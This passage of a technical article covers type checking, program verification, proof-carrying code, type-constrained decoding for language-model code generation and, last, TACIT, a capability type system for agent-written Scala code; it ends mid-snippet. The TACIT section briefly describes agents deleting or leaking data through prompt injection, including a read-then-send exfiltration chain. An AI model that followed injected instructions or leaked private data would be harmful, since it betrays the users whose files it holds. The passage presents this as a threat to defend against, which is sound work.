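# Compositional specification and checking of learned programs

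## Types, specifications and checking a program part by part

A type checker is a program that accepts or rejects another program without running it. It gives each small expression a label, called its *type*, which limits the values the expression can produce, and it works out the type of a larger expression from the types of its parts. The result is a *compositional guarantee*, which is a guarantee about the whole that follows from guarantees about the parts, without checking inside the parts again. Program verifiers work the same way but use richer labels called *specifications*, which state precisely what a program or part must do, and neither method depends on who wrote the program.

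That independence matters for *learned programs*, meaning programs written by a trained model and trained models that do the work of a program. How far the method applies to them depends on what a checker can read, which is ordinary text for some learned programs and only weights, the numbers set by training, for others.

### Syntax trees and typing rules

*A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (Timany, Krebbers and colleagues, 2024) explains type systems using a small teaching language, MyLang. The three lines below are a program in a fragment of MyLang, with the spelling slightly changed. The expression `let x = a in b` computes `a`, names the result `x`, and then computes `b`.

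```
let x = 2 + 3 in
let small = x < 10 in
if small then x else 0
```

A parser turns this text into a *syntax tree*, the structure of the program as nested expressions:

```
let x
├─ +
│  ├─ 2
│  └─ 3
└─ let small
   ├─ <
   │  ├─ x
   │  └─ 10
   └─ if
      ├─ small
      ├─ x
      └─ 0
```

Cardelli (1996), in *Type Systems*, gives the standard vocabulary for what happens next. A *judgment* is a formal assertion about the typing of a program, a *type rule* is an implication between judgments, and a *derivation* is a deduction that uses such rules. The judgment Γ ⊢ e : T means that expression e has type T under the assumptions Γ, where Γ is a list of names with their types. This program needs five rules:

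- Number: Γ ⊢ n : Int, for every whole number n.
- Name: if Γ contains x : T, then Γ ⊢ x : T.
- Operator: if Γ ⊢ a : Int and Γ ⊢ b : Int, then Γ ⊢ a + b : Int and Γ ⊢ a < b : Bool.
- Conditional: if Γ ⊢ c : Bool, Γ ⊢ a : T and Γ ⊢ b : T, then Γ ⊢ if c then a else b : T.
- Let: if Γ ⊢ a : S and Γ, x : S ⊢ b : T, then Γ ⊢ let x = a in b : T.

Applied from the leaves of the tree to the root, they give this derivation:

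| Expression | Rule | Assumptions in Γ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| `2`, `3` | Number | none | Int, Int |
| `2 + 3` | Operator | none | Int |
| `x`, `10` | Name, Number | x : Int | Int, Int |
| `x < 10` | Operator | x : Int | Bool |
| `small`, `x`, `0` | Name, Name, Number | x : Int, small : Bool | Bool, Int, Int |
| `if small then x else 0` | Conditional | x : Int, small : Bool | Int |
| `let small = …` | Let | x : Int | Int |
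| the whole program | Let | none | Int |

After checking `2 + 3`, the checker keeps only the assumption `x : Int`. If we replaced the sum with a thousand-line calculation of type `Int`, the checker would go through that calculation once, and every later row would stay the same. It visits each of this program's twelve nodes once, so its work grows with the length of the text, not with the number of ways the program can run.

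### Soundness and false alarms

The value of a type checker's acceptance depends on what happens when the program runs. The *Types* chapter of Software Foundations, a textbook written for a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs), describes a language even smaller than MyLang, with `true`, `false`, `0`, `succ` (add one), `pred` (subtract one), `iszero` and `if`. A program runs as a series of small rewriting steps, written t → t′. For example, `if true then 0 else succ 0` steps to `0`. A finished result such as `true` or `succ 0` is a *value*. A term that is not a value and has no next step is *stuck*, which represents a run-time error. `succ true` is stuck because it tries to add one to a truth value. Some terms get stuck only after taking a step, as when `succ (if true then true else true)` steps to `succ true`.

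A checker is *sound* if everything it accepts has the stated property. For these types, that property is that the program never gets stuck, and the usual proof uses two theorems.

- **Progress.** A well-typed term is either finished or able to take a step. If ⊢ t : T, then t is a value or t → t′ for some t′.
- **Preservation.** A step leaves the type as it was. If ⊢ t : T and t → t′, then ⊢ t′ : T.

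Progress and preservation together give soundness: if ⊢ t : T and t →* t′ (any number of steps), then t′ is not stuck. Preservation, applied at each step, shows that t′ also has type T, and progress then shows that t′ is not stuck.

Both proofs follow the syntax tree, as the checker does. When `if c then a else b` has type T, the conditional rule requires c to have type Bool. If c is finished, it can only be `true` or `false`, and the next step picks a branch. If c is unfinished, progress for this smaller term means that c can take a step, so the whole expression can too. Picking a branch keeps the type T because both branches already had it, which is why the rule requires them to agree. Timany and colleagues trace type soundness to Robin Milner's 1978 work, and the step-by-step proof to Andrew Wright and Matthias Felleisen in 1994. Robert Harper later reorganised that proof into progress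 and preservation.

A single careless rule can invalidate the result. An exercise in Software Foundations adds a rule that gives `succ t` type Bool whenever `t` has type Bool. `succ true` then has a type but is still stuck, so progress fails. The rules and the code that applies them are therefore part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold.

The opposite error is a *false alarm*, the rejection of a program that has the property. For example, `if false then 0 else true` always produces `true`, but Software Foundations proves that the rules do not give it the type Bool. The rule for conditionals requires both branches to have the same type, regardless of which one will run. The Tübingen course notes *Type Systems* describe such systems as conservative because they cover every possible run of a program and some impossible runs. In this example,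 the impossible run is the one that produces `0`.

In a language this small, the false alarm is a design choice. Every step shortens the term, so every program ends, and a checker could run the program and look at the result. With loops and recursion, a program may never end, so the checker can't rely on running it. *Rice's theorem*, from 1953, covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. It establishes that no algorithm can always finish and correctly determine whether a program has such a property. For example, if a program sets x to 17, runs some other program P, and then sets x to 18, the value of x stays at 17 only if P never finishes. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can decide whether P finishes for every P. Møller and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Static Program Analysis*, conclude that automated reasoning about software must in general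 approximate. A checker that always finishes and never accepts a bad program must therefore reject some good ones.

Designers of sound checkers accept some false alarms to avoid wrong acceptances, because a false alarm makes the program's author rewrite something, while one wrong acceptance voids the guarantee.

### Effects

The types above limit only the value that comes back. A function from text to integers may count the letters of its input, and it may also delete a file on the way. An *effect* is anything a program does besides returning a value, such as writing a file or sending a message. An effect system adds a set of effects to each judgment:

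Γ ⊢ e : T ! E

This means that e produces a value of type T and causes no effect outside the set E. The sets combine along the tree. If `a` has effects E₁ and `b` has effects E₂, then `let x = a in b` has effects E₁ ∪ E₂. For example, if `load` returns a text with the effect {read}, and `post` takes a text and has the effect {network}, then `let t = load() in post(t)` has the effects {read, network}. The checker can compute this without reading the body of either function. For a conditional, the checker includes the effects of both branches, even if one never runs, so effect systems raise false alarms for the same reason as plain types.

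The absence of a label is often the useful part. If "network" is missing from the set, the program sends nothing, provided that every primitive operation that can reach the network has the right label. Those primitives join the trusted base. (A *capability*, a program value that must be held in order to cause a given effect, is another route to the same control.)

Checked exceptions are an everyday example, in which a function's type lists the errors it may raise. In *Sound-By-Construction Type Systems*, Bahr, Garby and Hutton start from the soundness theorem they want for such a system and derive the typing rules that make the theorem's proof succeed.

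### Preconditions and postconditions

The return type Int doesn't specify which integer a method returns. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, lets the programmer be more exact by adding a *postcondition*, a statement that must be true when the method ends. In Dafny's official guide, the method `Abs` computes an absolute value, and its postcondition is that the result is never negative. If this statement were only a comment, nothing would prove it or keep it true when the code changed. A *precondition* is a statement that must be true when the method starts, and the caller is responsible for ensuring that it is.

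The logic behind this uses triples {P} S {Q}, which means that if P holds before the statement S runs, then Q holds afterwards. The course page *Proof Obligations in Dafny Programs* lists what one has to show for each kind of statement. For an assignment x := E, one shows that P implies Q with E in place of x. So to prove {n ≥ 0} m := n + 1 {m > 0}, one shows that n ≥ 0 implies n + 1 > 0. For two statements in sequence, S₁; S₂, one finds an intermediate condition R and shows {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q} separately. R has the same role as the assumption x : Int in the let rule, since the proof about S₂ can use nothing else about S₁.

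Function calls work the same way. The pair below adapts an example from the lecture slides *Software Specification* and adds preconditions. `requires` introduces a precondition and `ensures` a postcondition.

```
method Double(n: int) returns (d: int)
  requires 0 <= n
  ensures  d == 2 * n

method Triple(n: int) returns (t: int)
  requires 0 <= n
  ensures  t == 3 * n
{
  var d := Double(n);
  t := d + n;
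}
```

`Double` has no body here, and the verifier can check `Triple` without one. At the call, it must establish 0 ≤ n, which follows from `Triple`'s own precondition. After the call, it may assume d = 2n. The last line then gives t = d + n = 2n + n = 3n, which is the postcondition. Whether `Double` adds n to itself or runs a loop, its author proves its postcondition separately, and the proof of `Triple` remains valid as long as `Double`'s specification doesn't change.

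According to *Software Specification*, the verifier uses the body of only the method it is checking. It can therefore reject a correct program. Suppose `Double` computes n + n but its postcondition states only that d ≥ n. The verifier then rejects `Triple`, which calls `Double`, even though every run would give the right answer. Checking part by part works only when each specification states enough for its callers, so much of the work goes into the interfaces rather than the code.

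### Semantic typing

The function `same` takes an integer n and computes `if n < n then true else n`. The typing rules reject it because one branch is a boolean and the other is an integer. But no integer is smaller than itself, so `same` always returns its input, and using it as a function from Int to Int never causes a type error at run time.

*Semantic typing* assigns a type to a piece of code by proving how the code behaves, instead of by applying rules to its text. It is usually written with ⊨ instead of ⊢. For functions, ⊨ f : A → B means that for every value v that behaves as an A, running f on v never gets stuck, and if the run ends, its result behaves as a B. By this definition, ⊨ same : Int → Int holds, and the proof is the remark about n < n.

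Semantic typing still allows parts to be combined. Timany and colleagues prove a semantic counterpart for every typing rule of their language. For function calls, they prove that if Γ ⊨ f : A → B and Γ ⊨ a : A, then Γ ⊨ f a : B. So everything the rules accept is also semantically well typed, and they also prove that a semantically well-typed program never gets stuck. A program is therefore safe if some parts have been proved semantically well typed by hand and a checker has accepted the rest. However, no algorithm can decide semantic typing in general, and a proof may need what they call "arbitrarily interesting verification effort".

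Their main example is closer to real software. A module keeps a private counter that starts at zero. One function returns the counter's current value as a new "symbol" and raises the counter by one. Another takes a symbol and asserts that it is smaller than the counter, and the program gets stuck if the assertion is false. No type in the language can express that the assertion is always true, so the typing rules are not enough to show that the module is safe. A person can show this by arguing that only the module creates symbols, each symbol is smaller than the counter from the moment it is created, and the counter never goes down. Once this argument is turned into a formal proof, the module is known to be safe in any well-typed program.

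The argument depends on the counter being truly private, which progress and preservation do not guarantee. Timany and colleagues show this by adding an operation called `gremlin`, which may reset any integer in memory to zero. Both theorems still hold, because `gremlin` only replaces one integer with another. But if it resets the counter just after the module has issued symbol 0, the assertion becomes 0 < 0 and fails. They compare `gremlin` to reflection in Java before version 9, which let any code alter the private state of any object.

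The gap matters in practice because most "safe" languages let programmers bypass some of the checks. Rust, for instance, has blocks marked `unsafe`, in which the programmer may use operations that the checker would otherwise forbid. Progress and preservation do not cover programs with such blocks. Krebbers (2026), in *Mechanized verification of type systems using Iris*, presents the semantic method as a way to give types to unsafe code, with machine-checked proofs, and his applications include Rust.

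### Proof-carrying code

Other people need a reason to believe a proof done by hand. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) addresses this problem for operating systems. The kernel, the core of the system, publishes a safety policy. Anyone may then supply a machine-code program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof and runs the program if the proof is valid.

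*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) sets out the method in more detail. The policy contains rules on what operations a program may perform, and an interface of preconditions and postconditions. A fixed procedure computes one logical formula, the *verification condition*, from the code and the policy. If that formula is provable, the code is safe. The code's producer and consumer both compute the formula. The producer then looks for a proof, with any tools and however much time and effort it takes. The consumer runs a short proof checker once and can then run the code many times with no further checks.

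The consumer does not need to trust the producer. Cryptographic signatures show only where code comes from, and Necula objects that trusted people and the compilers they write also make mistakes. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is also safe. The consumer does have to trust the safety policy and the proof checker, but a naive version of the checker's core takes only a couple of pages of code. Necula applied the method to network packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. His filters, hand-written in machine code with proofs, ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in an interpreted language.

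His other worked example, a hand-optimised routine that adds up the integers in a list, shows how much a proof's guarantee depends on the policy. The precondition is that the input is a list of the right type, and the postcondition is that the result is an integer. The proof therefore establishes that the routine reads only valid memory and, if it ends, returns an integer. It does not establish that the integer is the sum, so a routine that always returned zero could carry an equally valid proof.

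Finding a proof is harder than checking one, and proof-carrying code leaves the finding to the code's producer. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato distinguish finding true assertions about a program from checking assertions that someone has supplied. They make precise the common belief that finding is harder, though a form of Rice's theorem applies to both tasks. Necula doubted that his own way of finding proofs would scale to programs of realistic size, and he had more hope for compilers that would write the proofs as they translated the code.

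Language models are a newer candidate for the producer's role. In *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, a Cambridge lecture, Khachaturov (2026) describes an arrangement in which a person provides a formal specification, a model generates code with a proof, and a compiler checks the proof. If the model takes a shortcut, the proof fails. He adds that a valid proof shows only that the code matches the specification, and that some properties, such as usability or security against unknown attacks, are difficult or impossible to formalise. The essay *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for a messy real application, a complete specification is often longer and harder to write than the application, and that verified code still has to work with unverified databases, parsers and libraries. The essay gives no measurements to support the claim about length. The summing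 routine still shows that a valid proof can leave out something the user wanted.

### Where learning enters

When a model writes the code, its output is text in a programming language, with a syntax tree, so a checker can treat it like any other code. The model takes the place of the untrusted producer, and the guarantee is exactly as strong as the specification and the trusted base.

Ordinary code can also call a model while it runs, for example to summarise a document or classify an image. A checker can still read the surrounding program, but the model is like `Double` without a body: a caller can rely on its postcondition only if something else ensures it. The program can test each answer as it arrives. Bowman's *Untyped Programs Don't Exist* treats a type as a statement of what must hold of an expression, separate from its enforcement, which may happen before the program runs, while it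 runs, or not at all. A run-time test can reject a malformed answer, but it usually can't check whether a well-formed summary is faithful to the document.

Finally, the model can be the program, as when a trained network steers a vehicle with no human-written logic between sensor and control. Each expression in program text has a defined meaning, so a checker can label it once and not examine it again. Weights are arrays of numbers with no such expressions. A checker can compute ranges of possible outputs layer by layer, but no weight or group of weights comes with a specification that it could confirm once in the same way.

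## Checking types while a language model writes code

A compiler normally checks a finished program. When a language model writes the program, software can check it much earlier, because the model produces text in *tokens*, short pieces such as `num`, `(` or `return`, one at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one and appends it to the program. *Constrained decoding* tests each drawn token before appending it. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a type system for this test. Its software blocks any token that would make it impossible to complete the program without a type error, and it works for a large subset of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types.

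Earlier systems of this kind checked only syntax, such as matching brackets. But when Mündler and colleagues had models generate TypeScript code, only 6% of compile errors on average were syntax errors. The other 94% were failed type checks.

### Valid beginnings

An ordinary type checker can't serve as the test, because it judges whole programs and half a program nearly always fails. What matters is whether some continuation exists. If L is the set of well-typed programs, its *prefix language* is

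Lᵖ = { s : for some text s′, s followed by s′ is in L }

A *completion engine* decides whether a partial program s belongs to Lᵖ. Generation starts with the empty text, which is in Lᵖ. If every new token keeps the text in Lᵖ, and the model may stop only when the text is in L itself, then every finished program is well typed. The argument applies to each token in turn, much as the preservation theorem applies to each step of a run.

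The engine is an automaton, a machine that reads the text character by character and moves between states. Each state records the piece of syntax under construction, the names declared so far with their types (the list Γ), and the type that the surrounding code requires. The automaton can be in several states at once, and it rejects the text when no state is left. In a *prefix automaton*, every state can lead to the end of a valid program, so the text can be completed exactly when at least one state is left. An ordinary automaton doesn't guarantee this, because it may have states that can't lead to a valid program.

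Mündler and colleagues build the automaton from smaller ones for names, numbers, operators and statements. Joining two prefix automata as alternatives gives another prefix automaton, and so does placing one after the other, provided the second accepts at least one text. These composition rules guarantee that the checker, like its parts, has no dead ends. The same construction handles half-written names. If Γ contains x : number and xy : string, the expression can still become a number or a string after the letter `x`, but only a string after `xy`.

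### Searching for a type

When an expression must have a particular type, the checker must also test whether the partial expression can be extended to one of that type. Suppose a function expects a string and the model has so far written an expression of type number. The text is a valid beginning only if adding operators, member accesses or calls can produce a string.

The engine determines this by searching a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. Addition leads from number back to number. The member `toString` leads from number to `() => string`, the type of a function that takes no arguments and returns a string, and a call leads from there to string. The search follows each path as far as it goes before trying another, and it marks the types it has visited to avoid loops.

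Marking alone does not make the engine's search stop, because types can keep getting longer. Every TypeScript value has a member `valueOf`, a function that returns the value, so `f.valueOf` has a longer type than `f`, `f.valueOf.valueOf` a longer one still, and so on. Mündler and colleagues cut off paths into types more complex than the start and the goal, unless those types contain basic types not yet explored. This can make the engine miss a route and reject a well-typed program, but it can't make the engine accept an ill-typed one, since each route it finds corresponds to real code.

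The partial program below comes from one of their benchmark tasks.

```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

At this point Γ contains text : string and num : number, along with the built-in functions. The first argument of `parseInt` must be a string. Five continuations fare as follows:

| Continuation | What the engine finds | Result |
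|---|---|---|
| `;` | the call's bracket is still open | reject |
| `ber` | the name becomes `number`, and Γ has no such name | reject |
| `()` | no call edge leaves the type number | reject |
| `, 10)` | the first argument would end as a number | reject |
| `.toString()` | number → `() => string` → string | accept |

A syntax filter rejects only the first. Without the type filter, CodeLlama 34B, a code-writing model from Meta, continued with `, 10)`, and the result didn't compile.

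### Masking tokens

In the last step, the software draws a token and runs the engine on the extended text. If the engine rejects the text, the software sets that token's probability to zero, rescales the others to add up to one, and draws again. Suppose each continuation is one token and the model gives `, 10)` a probability of 0.7, `.toString()` 0.2 and `;` 0.1. Once the engine has rejected `, 10)` and `;`, `.toString()` has a probability of 1.

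In the runs Mündler and colleagues counted, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time, so the engine usually runs once per token. Testing the whole vocabulary before every draw, as earlier systems did, exceeded the study's five-minute limit on every task. The draw-and-test loop increased the median time per task by 39.1% on one benchmark and 52.1% on the other.

Their proof covers a small core language. They tested the TypeScript engine, which is 11,249 lines of Python, against the official compiler. An error in the engine matters less than it would in an ordinary checker, because anyone can run the finished program through the official compiler. The error wastes an attempt but doesn't get an ill-typed program past the compiler.

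### What the experiments found

Mündler and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, all with openly available weights. The tasks came from TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises with unit tests, containing 159 and 384 exercises. The models wrote functions from a description, translated functions from Python, and repaired programs that had failed to compile. For HumanEval each model made four attempts per exercise, or 636 in all. Its results for writing from a description were:

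| Model | Programs that fail to compile, without → with type filter | Correct programs, without → with type filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 → 44 | 29.1% → 30.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 → 13 | 56.6% → 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 → 2 | 69.5% → 71.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 26 → 5 | 68.9% → 71.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 → 28 | 41.0% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 → 2 | 79.6% → 81.8% |

Averaged over the models, compile errors on this task fell by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. (The caption in the paper gives 74.8% and 56.0%, which do not match the averages of its columns.) A perfect syntax filter would have removed about 9% and 5% of these errors. The number of programs that passed the unit tests rose by 3.5% for writing, 5.0% for translation and 37.0% for repair. These are relative increases, and the large one for repair starts from a low base.

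The engine doesn't support all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the filter and used the filter only to regenerate the failures. The table therefore leaves out any false alarms the filter would have raised on programs that already compiled. Each failure also got a second attempt that the unfiltered baseline didn't get, so some of the fall may come from trying again.

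The compile errors that remain are mostly programs that the model never finished. In one HumanEval task, CodeLlama began to access a member `sort` on a number, which has no such member. The filter steered it to `toString`, and it then produced an endless chain of `slice`, `split`, `reverse` and `join` calls, each of which was a valid continuation. The guarantee applies only to finished programs, because a prefix automaton ensures that a partial program can be completed but not that the model will complete it.

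Every benchmark task is to write a single function. The typing rules also apply to longer programs, since the engine adds each finished function's signature to Γ and drops its local names, so later code depends only on the signature. The benchmarks don't test how often a model gets stuck when writing thousands of lines.

### Stronger models

A program that doesn't compile is never correct, so the type filter can add at most as many correct programs as there were compile failures. For Qwen2.5 32B, the best of the six models, that limit was 17 of 636 programs, or 2.7%, and the share of correct programs rose by 2.2 percentage points. Gemma 2 2B, a weaker model, gained only 1.1 of a possible 16 points. Over both benchmarks, the filter turned 21 of Qwen's failures into programs that compile, and 15 of those were correct. For Gemma 2 2B, the published percentages imply that about 15 out of 99 were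 correct.

Checking types during generation has more room to help in harder languages. Mündler and colleagues cite an evaluation on difficult Rust tasks in which 18% of programs from OpenAI's o1-mini, 27% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39% from DeepSeek R1 failed to compile. In OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, the rates were 40% to 60%. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones very likely fail less often.

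Strong models can also correct type errors after the fact. Mündler and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 32B the 292 HumanEval programs that had failed to compile, along with the compiler's messages. Without a filter, it produced a version that compiled for 256 of them, and the filter raised this to 279. Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, relied entirely on this kind of feedback with a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. Within 30 minutes, the model wrote 1,859 lines that passed Rocq, a proof assistant with a far stricter type system than TypeScript's. This shows that a strong model can satisfy a demanding checker without masking, but the experiment had no version with masking, so whether masking would have reduced the number of attempts is unknown.

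Masking also needs the probabilities for the next token, which commercial services usually do not return. Users of the strongest closed models therefore usually cannot add type-constrained decoding themselves. The provider would have to run the engine, as some already do to make answers follow a JSON schema, which describes the fields a structured answer must have.

### How masking distorts the output

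Masking removes a token only when no valid program can follow it, so it can keep tokens after which the model is unlikely to write a valid program. The endless chain of calls is an extreme case of this problem.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A model starts a program with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. It continues in a well-typed way 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. If we let the model write freely and keep only the well-typed programs, we keep 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of all programs with A as the start and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 with B, so about 91% of the programs we keep start with B. Masking also produces only well-typed programs, but 90% of them start with A, because A is a valid beginning and the mask leaves it available. After A, the mask forces the model into well-typed continuations that together had only a 1% probability.

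*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* reports this effect for syntax filters. In experiments on program synthesis and language tasks, masking produced outputs that were grammatical but unlikely under the model. With repeated sampling, the paper's algorithm, ASAp, brings the frequency of each output closer to what the model would give if its invalid outputs were discarded. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues warn that when valid continuations have low probability, masking can push a model into text that is valid at each step but wrong as a whole. They propose a two-step procedure that needs no retraining.

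Wrong answers can also look ordinary. Mündler and colleagues describe one success in which Gemma 2 2B, translating from Python, wrote `s.split()`. TypeScript requires an argument there, and the filter led the model to `s.split(' ')`. That compiles, but Python's version splits at any run of spaces, while the TypeScript version splits at every space, so two spaces in a row produce an empty string.

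The evidence so far favours masking for types, despite the distortion it causes. Masking increased the number of correct programs for all six models on every task. But the experiment applied it only to programs that had failed to compile, so it could not have broken a correct one. Masking every program from the start could also break correct programs, and the experiment did not test this.

### Writing typing decisions instead of text

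Masking also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't correct a typing rule that the model has learned wrongly. *TyFLow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with CodeT5, an older code model, and a Java function that should return the first odd element of a list. The correct line returns an `Integer` object although the function's declared return type is `int`, which Java allows because it converts `Integer` to `int` automatically. CodeT5 gave this line a low probability and used an undeclared variable instead. A type filter removed the bad line but did not make the correct one more likely, and CodeT5 then produced a line that was well typed but still wrong.

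TyFlow has the model write a typing derivation, which determines the program. It starts from the goal ⊢ p : t, in which both the program p and its type t are unknown, whereas a derivation normally starts from a finished program. The model then chooses typing rules until both are fully determined. Each rule fixes part of the program. For example, choosing the rule for function calls means that p must consist of a function and an argument.

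In one example, the task is to write a function that returns its boolean input and apply it to `true`. The answer is `(λx:bool. x) true`, where `λx:bool. x` is the function that takes a boolean x and returns x.

| Goal | The model's decision | Program so far |
|---|---|---|
| ⊢ p : t | function call | p₁ p₂ |
| ⊢ p₁ : t₁ → t₂ | function definition | (λx₁:t₃. p₃) p₂ |
| x₁ : t₃ ⊢ p₃ : t₄ | variable, with the name x and the type bool | (λx:bool. x) p₂ |
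| ⊢ p₂ : bool | the constant `true` | (λx:bool. x) true |

The first decision creates two smaller goals, one for p₁ and one for p₂. Between decisions, TyFlow matches the chosen rule against the goal and updates the remaining goals with the result. After the third decision, the function's input has type bool, so the last goal requires a bool. A decision that doesn't fit its goal fails. The model receives the task description, its earlier decisions and the current goal. The goal lists the names in scope with their types, so the model doesn't have to work them out from the earlier text.

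Huang and colleagues create training data by running a type checker on existing programs and translating each derivation into a list of decisions. They prove that the derivations that build programs match ordinary typing derivations one to one, so any well-typed program can become training data and any completed list of decisions gives a well-typed program. The method requires typing rules in a suitable form and a fine-tuned model, whereas masking works with an unmodified model.

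Huang and colleagues report that TyFlow removed all type errors under the type system they implemented and substantially increased the number of programs that passed every unit test, compared with the same kind of model writing programs as text. Having a model write a program and a typing proof one after the other did worse. These results support the claim that learning typing decisions helps a model write correct programs. The benefit is less clear for frontier models, which have already been trained on enormous amounts of typed code.

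Mündler's engine checks in advance that an unfinished expression can reach the required type. In TyFlow's published algorithm, by contrast, the model may choose a rule that leads to a goal with no solution, and the attempt then fails. A completed TyFlow derivation is always well typed, and so is a finished program produced by masking, but neither method guarantees that the model will finish.

### Types inside training

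Bruno Gavranović, posting as bgavran (2026), announced the essay *Types and Neural Networks* on 20 April. The essay grew out of asking how to train a network to produce a *dependent pair* that is correct by construction. In a dependent pair, the first value determines the type of the second. For example, the first could be a number n and the second a list with exactly n entries.

A summary by TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, sets out the proposal with a simpler type, `Either A B`, whose values are either an A marked `Left` or a B marked `Right`. One way to make a network produce such values is to write

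f(x, p) = if c(x, p) then Left(g(x, p)) else Right(h(x, p))

where x is the input and p the trained weights. Every output has the right type. But training works by small changes to p that reduce the error, and the condition c returns only true or false. A small change in p usually leaves it where it was, so training gets no signal about whether the choice of branch was wrong.

Gavranović replaces the condition with a function that returns a probability for each branch, alongside one function that produces an A and another that produces a B. Training can then gradually shift the probabilities towards the right branch. At the end the program draws a branch and takes the value from the matching function, so the output is still well typed. The network learns which kind of value to produce, whereas a mask would only forbid the wrong kinds. In a Hacker News discussion of the essay, bgavran adds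 that for richer type systems the test that masking relies on may not be possible, because no algorithm can always decide whether a given beginning can be completed into an expression of a given type.

TechFeed lists fewer type errors and more meaningful outputs as expected benefits, and its evidence is an analogy with chess. AlphaZero, which used the rules of chess during training, plays far above human level and never makes an illegal move, while the much larger GPT-4 plays at an intermediate level and makes illegal moves in 30% of games. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure, because AlphaZero also learned from a huge number of games against itself. Most programming tasks also lack an outcome as clear as a win in chess.

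Some of the supporting software exists. *TensorType* (Gavranović, 2026) describes a library in Idris 2, a language with dependent types, for networks that work on trees as well as rectangular arrays of numbers. The compiler rejects programs that try to access a position a given tree doesn't have. This checks the code that defines and runs a network, but it doesn't show that a network trained this way writes better typed programs. One commenter on Hacker News thought the approach would struggle to catch on without a working demonstration, and Gavranović argued for the idea in reply but didn't offer one. The approach is still a proposal, while type masking and TyFlow both have measured results.

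### A well-typed function that deletes the wrong file

Suppose a user asks for a function that deletes a draft and keeps the original, and a model writes this:

```
function removeDraft(draft: string, original: string): void {
  unlinkSync(original);
}
```

`unlinkSync` deletes the file at a given path, and a function that calls it on the wrong file can still be well typed. After `unlinkSync(`, a type filter accepts either `draft` or `original`, because both are strings. TyFlow's variable rule would also close the goal with either name. The filter can't change which of the two names the model gives a higher probability, and training on typing decisions helps only if it happens to make the model better at following the request.

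The types do prevent other mistakes, such as passing a number as the path, misspelling `draft`, calling `draft` as if it were a function, or leaving out the argument. In the core language that Mündler and colleagues start from, soundness also rules out type errors at run time. Full TypeScript doesn't guarantee this. If `a` is an empty array of numbers, the compiler by default gives `a[0]` the type number, although its value at run time is `undefined`.

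The function's result type, `void` (no useful value), doesn't show that the function deletes a file. Limiting which files it can touch requires control of effects such as deletion, and proving that it deletes the draft and leaves the original alone requires a specification that mentions both files. Fang and Xiong point out that generated code can compile, pass the type checker and pass the available tests but still do something other than what the user meant.

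Richer types could catch this mistake. If drafts and originals had separate, incompatible types, and the delete function accepted only drafts, the engine would reject `original` as soon as the model had written enough of the name to rule out every other name. But someone would have to decide beforehand that the difference matters, and the code that labels paths as drafts would have to be correct.

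## TACIT, a type system that limits what agent-written code can touch

Hidden effects like the deletion in `removeDraft` matter most when nobody reads the code before it runs. This is common with *agents*, which are language models that work through a task using tools such as a file reader, a command line or an email account. An agent can delete or leak something by mistake, or because of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page and the model follows them.

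*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), a system from the Swiss university EPFL. Under TACIT, an agent can act only by submitting short programs in Scala 3, a typed programming language. The Scala compiler checks each program, and TACIT runs it only if it passes.

Rules that permit or forbid single actions can't stop every leak. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a private file and to send text to the company that hosts its model. If it reads the file and then sends the contents, the company gets private data even though each action was allowed. A sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, doesn't prevent this because it also allows each step. TACIT uses types to track the private data from one step to the next.

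### Capture sets

A file handle is a typical capability, since code needs it to read or write the file. In most languages, a function's type doesn't show whether the function holds one. Scala's experimental *capture checking* adds to each type a *capture set*, which lists the capabilities that a value of that type may hold.

For example, let `f` be a handle for a file. The function `(s: String) => f.write(s)` takes a text and writes it to that file. Its type is `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns no useful value and `{f}` is the capture set. The arrows in function types have these meanings:

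| Type | Capabilities the function may hold |
|---|---|
| `String -> Unit` | none |
| `String ->{f} Unit` | `f` |
| `String ->{f, g} Unit` | `f` and `g` |
| `String => Unit` | any |

A function with a smaller set works wherever the program allows a larger one, so a function of any type in the table also has every type below it. A function with an empty set is *pure*, which means it can compute a result from its input but can't write to a file, print or send a message.

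The compiler infers a function's capture set by collecting every capability that its body uses. If a logger `lg` writes to the file `out`, its type is `Logger^{out}`, and a function that calls `lg` has the set `{lg}`. The compiler can check code that receives this function using only the function's type. Like an effect set, a capture set may list a capability that no run uses. It is more specific than an effect label such as "write" because it identifies the particular file.

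### A wrapper for classified data

TACIT returns the contents of secret files inside a wrapper type called `Classified`. An agent can work on the contents through the method `map`:

```
trait Classified[T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`map` applies a function to the hidden value and wraps the result again. The arrow `->` in its signature means that the function has to be pure. The following snippet reads a key, removes the spaces around it and saves it to another secret file:

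```
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val key = readClassified("secrets/key.txt")
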